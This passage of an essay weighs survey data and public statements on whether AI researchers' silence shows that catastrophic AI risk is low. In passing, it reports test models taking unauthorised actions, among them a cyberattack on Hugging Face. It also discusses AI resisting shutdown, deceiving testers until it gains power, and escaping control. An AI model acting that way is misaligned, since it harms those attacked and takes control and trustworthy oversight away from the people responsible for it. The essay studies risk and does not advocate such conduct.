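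The other answers are mixed, and they don't suggest that researchers secretly expect catastrophe either. While 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would.

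AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024, but its FAQ from late 2025 still listed the results as "coming soon", and they seem not to have come out since. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the general extinction question and still compared their answers with the human answers from 2023. The best-known figures for what AI researchers think about extinction are therefore three years old.

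### One greatest worry

The finding that 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry comes from a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers on a preprint site, where researchers share work before a journal has accepted it. They analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

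The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk, and 4.0% worried about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want and whether people can stop them if they don't. Only 1.4% said nothing worried them. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the team's main coder writes that the 3% share for existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

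A more generous count would add the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. The five categories together come to 12%, or less if some answers were placed in more than one. But this count would presumably miss someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to engineer a pandemic, because that answer would go under malicious use, even though such a pandemic could be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Karanam notes that few of those who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so the number of people missed this way is unknown.

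Of the researchers the UCL team asked, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or roughly equalled the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

None of this contradicts the 2023 survey, because Grace's team asked for a probability and O'Donovan's team asked for a top priority. Much like O'Donovan's respondents, the 2023 respondents put nearer dangers first when asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. False information such as deepfakes ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful ranked tenth.

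In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So about a third of all respondents held both views. Most of them would presumably have given the same answer as the 87% in the UCL survey.

But a 5% chance of losing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, so it is puzzling that researchers would rank this risk below deepfakes. Perhaps researchers, like most people, worry about what is close and visible rather than about probability multiplied by harm. Or perhaps many wrote "5%" without believing it the way they believe that misinformation is spreading. The oddly high answers to the control question suggest that the second explanation is at least part of the answer.

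The UCL result makes it unlikely that most researchers in mid-2024 expected a catastrophe. Someone who gave extinction a 50% chance would hardly name hype as the main problem with AI, as 5.1% did. But the AI Impacts survey did not imply that most researchers expected one. Researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment, at 5% against 1% of those who did not.

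### What each team says about the other

Both teams have criticised the other's methods, and some of the criticism is fair.

The AI Impacts and UCL teams count responses differently. Grace, in the AI Impacts FAQ, puts the UCL response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because the higher one counts every survey that someone started and the lower one counts only the responses included in the analysis. The 15% for AI Impacts counts everyone who answered at least one question. If both teams count only people who reached the end, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL, so the AI Impacts rate is about two and a half times as high.

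Grace also objects that the UCL team reported no effort to measure or reduce non-response bias, the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey think differently from those who ignore it. She points out that the team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys, which is a large share. The team says it kept only surveys whose respondents had agreed to a consent form, which is an ordinary ethical rule.

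AI Impacts did more to address non-response bias. Besides hiding the survey's topic and paying participants, it looked up demographic details of many researchers who had not replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia also took part less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction. These two biases affect the results in different directions, and neither is large.

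Nobody can look up the opinions of people who don't answer a survey. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why, and only twelve used it. Two of the twelve said they wanted to prevent effects they expected this kind of research to have. Between them, they feared that it would help campaigns that aim to slow AI down and would draw attention away from "systemic problems" towards long-term risks.

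In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents, or roughly 1,570 people, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if every researcher who did not reply would have given a lower chance, about 8% of those contacted gave 5% or more. That would make the worried a small minority, but it is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried. The true share is probably much closer to 58% than to 8%, since the invitation did not mention risk. Still, the survey alone cannot prove that most AI researchers see a serious chance of extinction.

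O'Donovan and colleagues instead object that AI Impacts was wrong to treat researchers as experts who can forecast such things, and that asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain the researchers' views are. The first objection is reasonable, and Grace and colleagues themselves say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. But it matters less for the argument from silence than for an estimate of the risk. The argument from silence assumes that experts would be worried if there were a danger, so it depends on whether they are worried, which even bad forecasters can report accurately. The second objection seems wrong, because the AI Impacts paper discusses at length how much its respondents disagree.

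Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, funded the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Grace replies that much of the money she raised for it was for paying respondents, in order to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then bias the results to please a funder. This is a good answer to the charge that she tilted the results, but it doesn't address the choice of questions. A group with no interest in extinction probably wouldn't have asked about it in four ways. But the UCL team had views as well. It ended its paper by urging policymakers to deal with risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks", and it never asked anyone how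 likely a catastrophe was.

The most awkward criticism for AI Impacts is that researchers' estimates may depend on the form in which they are asked to answer. In a 2023 study of existential risk forecasts, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. One group received examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If a researcher's estimate of 5% fell by as much, it would become about 1 in 20 million.

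Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this happened to her respondents. Someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to type a whole number would probably have typed 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant something tiny. Researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, but they should have given lower ones if a little familiarity with rare events were enough to reduce the estimate.

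Her first two points are persuasive for the people who answered 10% or 20%, but less so for those who answered 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely but not impossible". It is also unclear which format Karger's participants should have trusted. The lightning example may have lowered their estimates, just as percentages raise other people's. The AI Impacts medians are best read as showing that respondents are willing to take extinction seriously, and the exact number means little.

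Answers to a question that avoided numbers give some support to this reading. In 2022, another team asked computational linguistics researchers whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Only 327 people took part out of a target population of 6,323, so non-response is an even bigger worry there. But the respondents were a fairly ordinary group of researchers, and they didn't have to convert a vague feeling into a percentage.

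### Speaking without being asked

Anonymous answers don't help members of the public who are waiting for experts to raise the alarm, because that requires researchers to speak publicly. Far more researchers did so between 2023 and 2026.

After the extinction statement of May 2023, the most quotable warnings came from the field's leaders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Bengio gave a 20% probability of catastrophe. The paper also describes a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe, which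 is more than the surveys support. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance.

In 2026 the warnings became more specific and spread to staff. At the World Economic Forum early that year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that they would favour slower development, though both doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to ask the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. By September, more than 1,300 had signed.

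Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind were among those who signed a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This was a very different group from the worried outsiders of 2015. According to Fortune (2026), one of their central concerns was that AI systems might take over designing their successors while having goals their developers did not intend.

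The statement does not mention extinction, however, and people could sign it for milder reasons. Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, which vary a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and of coordinating "to survive". Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. All 1,171 signatories signed a warning about control, but they should not all be counted as predicting doom.

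Blunter statements followed in early September. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Altman and other OpenAI leaders said that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. OpenAI's chief scientist argued for slowing research down (Deutscher, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, 2026). Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

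Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time colleagues who were staying backed him up in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

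Marks's remark about seniority seems to conflict with the 2023 survey, in which seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. Both could be right, because he was describing people at AI companies in 2026, who see unreleased models, while AI Impacts surveyed published researchers three years earlier. But Marks was giving his impression of what colleagues think, and because he leads a safety team, he may hear from the worried ones more often. Hubinger's "we" has the same weakness. An anonymous poll of the whole staff would be better evidence than either remark.

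Some former insiders went further than Hubinger. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

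Averaging such figures is not a reliable way to find out what the field thinks, because people who volunteer a probability of extinction in public are more likely than others to have a high one. This selection effect affects the surveys much less.

Later in September, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced systems more slowly, and Altman agreed (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026). The same month, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) released *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, with Hinton, Bengio and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the co-authors. By October, a general news report, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), could mention in passing that leaders of these companies were calling for a slowdown.

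Staff were probably speaking more openly because of events than because of arguments. Over the summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had taken actions nobody had authorised, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents gave staff concrete examples to cite, which researchers in 2015 did not have.

Sceptics continued to speak up. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Coxon's warning had divided scientists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had already noted that experts themselves are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk. Anyone following the debate in late 2026 can therefore compare reasons on both sides.

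Ordinary researchers may also have become keener on slowing AI development, though the survey questions differ too much to establish a trend. In the UCL survey of 2024, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress. The difference could reflect a big change in opinion, but it could also come from a smaller or more worried sample, or from a question that mentioned only the most advanced AI.

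### Technical papers

If practitioners speak to reporters but never write about the hazard in their own papers, a sceptic might suspect that they don't take it seriously as science. The share of all AI papers that concern safety would be a useful measure, but it depends heavily on how safety is defined. A paper on stopping a chatbot from swearing, or on making a driverless car brake for pedestrians, may count as safety research without having any connection to extinction.

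A narrower count is easier to interpret. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) searched a large preprint site for papers with "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, in the title or abstract. The phrase refers to AI improving AI, which worried many signatories of the July statement. The search found 173 papers up to 17 October 2026, 153 of them from that year.

| Period in 2026 | New papers |
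|---|---|
| January–June | 16 |
| July | 13 |
| August | 18 |
| September | 51 |
| 1–17 October | 55 |

The topic had produced 20 papers in all the years before 2026, then more than 20 in a single fortnight. Not all of these are warnings. The count includes surveys, position papers and work by people trying to build such systems. It is also tiny compared with the field. O'Donovan's team gathered 43,325 AI papers from about four years just to find people to invite. The typical AI paper still discusses catastrophe as little as it did in 2015.

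### Who is still silent

As of late 2026, the heads of two of the leading companies building the most advanced AI have warned of catastrophe, and so have many of the scientists who work under them. Researchers also give a probability when asked for one. Neither group is silent about the dangers, so Premise 5 is false for both.

The average AI researcher has still not spoken publicly about catastrophic risk. O'Donovan's team found 165,226 different authors in the papers it gathered. If all of the roughly 1,300 company employees who had signed the July statement by September were among those authors, they would make up 0.8% of the total. Counting interviews, resignations and social media posts would raise the share who have spoken, but probably not to anywhere near half.

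A rough estimate from survey data suggests that a researcher's public silence is very weak evidence of her opinion. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose that the same share of all AI researchers hold this view, that 0.8% of all researchers have signed a public statement on AI risk, and that every signatory holds this view. Then nearly 99% of the researchers who hold it have not signed a statement, and learning that a particular researcher has not signed should lower the probability that she holds it from 58% to 57.7%.

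Even in the worst case, where only 8% of researchers give the outcome a probability of 5% or more, about nine in ten of that 8% have signed nothing. These figures are approximate because they come from different years and different lists of people, but they would have to be badly wrong for a missing signature to be strong evidence of what someone thinks. The silence of the "large, quiet majority" that Manning described in 2023 is also weak evidence, since many of its members, when asked in private, gave catastrophe a higher probability than they would accept for a plane crash.

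At least up to 2024, some researchers were also still silent because they ranked the risk low. That year, about 93% of the UCL respondents named something other than existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Their answers are better evidence than a missing signature because they were explicitly invited to mention catastrophe. The result is evidence against most of them thinking catastrophe probable, but hardly any evidence against a one-in-twenty chance. The fieldwork also took place two years before the incidents and warnings of 2026, so the proportions may have changed.

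Less is known about researchers in China. The UCL team offered its survey only in English, and 8% of the respondents who gave a country worked in China. The most prominent signatories of the July statement work for American companies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they believe in and how they would address them. It predicts that for now their answers would contradict each other, with no clear majority.

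## Whether AI researchers have looked, and whether they could tell

A researcher's lack of concern about an AI catastrophe is evidence that the risk is low only if she has studied the question and would have recognised the danger if there were one. She may never have considered the question, or may have considered it without the skills to answer it.

### The case that their calm is informed

People who build AI systems watch them fail every day. Grace's first survey asked machine learning researchers what people who worried about AI most misunderstood about it, and 74 wrote an answer. Grace (2017) understood many of them to be saying that AI's few impressive demonstrations covered a large fraction of what it could do, and that it failed at slight variations on those tasks. On her reading, they thought human-level machines had to be very far off because nobody knew how to build a general AI.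 Grace was already worried about AI risk, but she wrote that it would be "truly shocking" if she were right about the state of the art and the researchers were wrong.

AI researchers also remember a long history of failed predictions. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards human-level AI in two months, according to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport says that futurists have been peddling the idea of self-improving AI since the 1960s, that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% similarly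 thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

A researcher who has seen the promised arrival of human-level AI postponed several times has a decent reason to discount the next promise, and she can do so without publishing her reasons. Scientists rarely publish refutations of ideas they consider far-fetched. But some sceptics have explained their views in print. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue AI would face many physical limits before it could cause extinction, and that researchers would have several natural points to intervene.

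The appeal to failed predictions is weaker now that sceptical predictions have recently failed too. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Newport's post appeared in September 2026, and by late November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Neither result shows that superintelligence is close, and Williams doubts that it is. But a researcher who stopped listening because the forecasts of the 1960s were wrong is relying on a pattern that no longer holds.

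### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is a much more careful argument for low concern. Narayanan leads a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents, so he is a practitioner in the sense used here.

They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly and under human control. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and institutions then reorganise around them. Most of the benefits and harms come in the later stages, which take decades. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. A sudden advance in a laboratory would therefore not suddenly change who or what holds power.

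In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but dispute that very capable systems must become powerful enough to escape control. Their main example is a well-known thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do it. They argue that nobody would give such a system important decisions before it had proved itself on small ones, and that a robot that broke traffic laws because someone asked it to fetch paperclips quickly would soon be sent back to be fixed.

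That is a good answer for systems that misbehave openly. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well in tests and badly once it has power, because such a system would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deception an engineering problem. They write that developers can examine a system's internals and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Much of their disagreement with people who fear a loss of control is about whether detection will keep up.

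They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative risk". By this they mean a risk that may turn out to be zero once people know more. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. That number came from the limits of their measurements. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further observations settled which. By contrast, more observation would not remove most of the uncertainty about nuclear war.

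Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can give a meaningful probability for the risk, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This is a weaker claim than many readers might take from the word "speculative". They do not say that the risk is zero, or even that it is 0.1%, so anyone who cites them as experts who have put the risk low is attributing to them an estimate they refuse to make.

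They also say that they do not try to describe the world beyond the medium term. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. In a separate note on the automation of AI research, he wrote that AI is nowhere near an intelligence explosion, but that human control could break down in a fully closed loop, where AI builds its successors. He thinks regulators should consider targeting such a loop.

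So at least one prominent practitioner with low concern has examined the hazard closely and can say what would change his mind. A researcher's silence doesn't show that they have done either. Probably few of the researchers who ignored the subject in 2015 were relying on this argument, since the essay dates the sceptics' emergence as a camp to 2024 and describes the scholarship on their side as still taking shape.

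### What researchers know of the arguments

In a 2025 survey, Severin Field asked researchers what they knew about the case for concern, which is one way to find out how many have looked at it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

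| Idea | What it means | Had at most heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
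| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here because it is the usual explanation of why a system with a harmless goal might resist human control. Of Field's respondents, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and another 16% knew it a little. Field's abstract incorrectly describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

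Testing people's vocabulary can make them seem to know less than they do. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, both textbook topics in machine learning. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some respondents evidently accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Field's figures are better evidence that most researchers have not read the safety literature than that most have never thought about the problem.

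Field also found that the people who knew least were the least worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". Familiarity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, though Field calls the link strong. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well. Of these, 15% (about four people) agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

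Field's data cannot show that researchers are calm because they don't know the arguments and would worry if they learned them, though he leans toward that view. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Someone who expects AGI within ten years may also both worry more and read more, without the reading having caused the worry.

The sample makes this problem worse. It included about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. They firmly disagreed that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. A small group who know all the terms and are very worried could produce much of a weak correlation, even if learning the terms changed no one else's mind. The response rate was about 10%, and people interested in safety may also have been more likely to answer.

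Field did run an experiment that tests the causal claim more directly. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. The survey software randomly gave each person one of four texts:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises the case for concern;
- a warning about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
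- a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, as a baseline.

Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is unlikely to overturn an opinion formed over a career.

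The written comments are better evidence than the averages of whether researchers have looked into the case for concern. One respondent complained that the reading extrapolated "naively from a graph". Another compared it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of inferring human-level intelligence from the number of transistors on a chip, and added that many essays had already answered that argument. These respondents had encountered the case for concern before, or at least arguments like it, and rejected it for reasons they could state.

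Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but this does not show that researchers are concerned. Since 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main ideas behind the concern, at least 40% must have agreed while barely knowing that idea. Agreement does not amount to alarm either, because 43% of respondents thought the risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

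### Five per cent without much thought

AI Impacts used a simpler question and a much larger sample to find out whether researchers had looked. Its 2023 survey asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the effects that machines smarter than people would have on society. The five answers ranged from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" (for people with a particular interest in the subject). Only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

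Respondents who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" had at most discussed it a few times. AI Impacts reports that their median probability of human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

This helps to answer Scientific American's charge of a bias towards alarm. If people obsessed with AI risk had rushed to take part and pushed the median up to 5%, it should have fallen without them, and it did not. Other biases are still possible. The questions themselves, for example, could have swayed the casual respondents along with everyone else. But enthusiasts are not the only people who give extinction a noticeable probability.

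It also gives us less reason to trust the number. A person who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines, and then gives them a 5% chance of ending humanity, is reporting a hunch rather than a calculated estimate. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should often respond to them with more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact figures.

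Anyone who dismisses the 5% estimate because the respondents had not thought about the question should also dismiss a guess of 0% from the same people, and the silence of researchers who have not thought about it.

Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher probabilities, which fits poorly with the theory of informed calm. If researchers who study the hazard tend to discover that it is imaginary, those who have thought about it longest should give the lowest probabilities. Part of the explanation may be that people who dismiss an idea stop thinking about it. A researcher who rejected the subject after an hour would probably tick "a little". But such researchers cannot have been the majority of those who ticked the two lowest answers, because half of that group gave a probability of 5% or more.

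The result is also some evidence against Field's theory. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for low concern, thinking about the subject should make a large difference to how concerned people are. It made only a small difference in this survey, which was 25 times the size of his. Perhaps even a thoughtful person would find little decisive evidence.

A few hundred careful researchers could find a hazard on behalf of the whole field, much as a few inspectors can check a bridge for everyone who drives across it. In that case, the public should listen to those few hundred. The silence of thousands of others, who work on translation or medical imaging and have never examined the question, is not additional evidence.

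### Questions nobody is paid to answer

Sociologists of science use the term "undone science" for research that nobody is funded or rewarded to do. To outsiders, a subject that nobody has studied can look much like one that researchers have studied and found harmless. People used CFCs for four decades before anyone examined their effect on the ozone layer.

There are reasons to expect undone science in AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that the field has crowded around popular ideas throughout its history and explored unfashionable ones too little. For decades it sidelined neural networks, the method behind almost all of today's systems. A field that neglected its most profitable idea for that long could easily neglect a question about hazards that leads to no product. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but that growth doesn't necessarily help.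 The essay cites a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, a majority of researchers agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. The question did not mention catastrophic risk, so this is only indirect evidence that industry influence has held back work on that risk.

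Donors and AI companies now fund research on catastrophic risk, so the subject is no longer wholly neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety research focuses too much on what harmful things a model can do and too little on what happens after release. They point to a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI. This criticism is compatible with the growth in funding, since a field can have a great deal of work on dangerous capabilities and hardly any on whether those capabilities would lead to disaster. Some of the work is also very recent, including most of the papers on recursive self-improvement. Researchers who said nothing about self-improving AI in 2020 were working at a time when almost nobody in the field had published on it.

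The AI researcher David Krueger writes in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, that before deep learning took off in 2012, he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, and could see that this would threaten humanity if it were true. But he "figured researchers must have good reasons not to be worried".

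After ten years in the field, Krueger believed the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as driving. When outsiders later raised the question, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In his experience, the researchers were often the ones who did not know the arguments.

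Krueger had made the argument from silence himself, as a young insider. If many newcomers reasoned as he did, each took the others' calm as evidence that the risk was low, and their own calm then became evidence for the others. An outsider would have seen thousands of unworried experts, but their opinions would not have been independent. As with the fifty people who follow one norm, their agreement would have been little stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

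Krueger's account is one person's recollection, formed after he had become worried, but Field's figures on familiarity fit it reasonably well. Krueger is perhaps too hard on his colleagues when he calls the reasons cultural. Repeated disappointment was real evidence in 2012 that human-level AI was far away, though it was a much worse reason for not asking what would follow if it arrived.

### Building a system and foreseeing its effects

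Even a researcher who has looked for the danger might not recognise it. Building a system and predicting what it will do to society are different skills, and people who argue from silence often treat them as one.

Grace drew this distinction when she sorted the researchers' objections in 2017. She deferred to the researchers on objections about AI itself, such as how far current methods were from general intelligence. But she saw no reason to defer on objections about unemployment, or about whether AI would end up ruling or fighting people, because these were questions about society that the relevant social scientists had not settled.

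Builders can misjudge how their own products will work even in ordinary use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis in hospital patients. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly "predicting" what the doctor already knew. The developers of an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and it behaved erratically in longer ones.

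Effects on society are even harder to foresee. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of a 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his predictions about social effects were mostly wrong, even in direction. They add that the harm some chatbots do by flattering users surprised most observers, and that the election manipulation many people expected had not happened by September 2025.

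Poor foresight of this kind can produce false alarms as well as missed hazards. It is a reason to give practitioners' opinions about the effects of AI, whether calm or worried, less weight than their opinions about how it works, but it does not show that they are too calm. Professional forecasters are no substitute, since the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal misjudged the technology itself.

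A loss of control raises both technical and institutional questions. Practitioners can test by experiment whether a system would try to avoid being switched off, which is largely a technical question. Whether it would succeed also depends on banks, power companies, armies and governments, which most machine learning researchers have never studied. A practitioner might therefore be right that a model has dangerous tendencies but wrong about whether they matter, or the reverse.

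Some people think the danger will be easy to recognise because it will build up gradually. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects annoying machines, and then belligerent ones, long before any really dangerous ones. Schneier concludes that people will see new security risks coming long before they arrive. The unauthorised actions that AI models took during testing in the summer of 2026 roughly fit Brooks's prediction.

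If he is right, practitioners' silence should become more informative as systems improve, because there will be more for them to notice. By the same reasoning, their silence in 2015 was weak evidence that the risk was low, since the annoying machines did not yet exist. But Krueger points out that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system would kill everyone. If the most dangerous systems are also good at hiding what they would do, practitioners could watch closely and still see nothing unusual.

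### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues that the people most certain about a technology are one step away from those who test it. They rely on the test results and are committed to the technology. The people who run the tests are quite uncertain because they know how messy the tests were, so MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to assume that those closest to a technology are the most sure about it. Uncertainty is also higher among outsiders who distrust the institutions involved. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from where people produce the knowledge.

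An AI researcher's position on this graph depends on the question. The teams that test the most advanced models are closest to the question of how those models behave under test. An AI researcher who uses such a model to read medical scans is one step further away. If the pattern holds, she will be confident whether or not the models are dangerous, so her confidence is not evidence that they are safe. Many more researchers are in her position than on the testing teams, so most of the calm that outsiders see could come from researchers in the trough.

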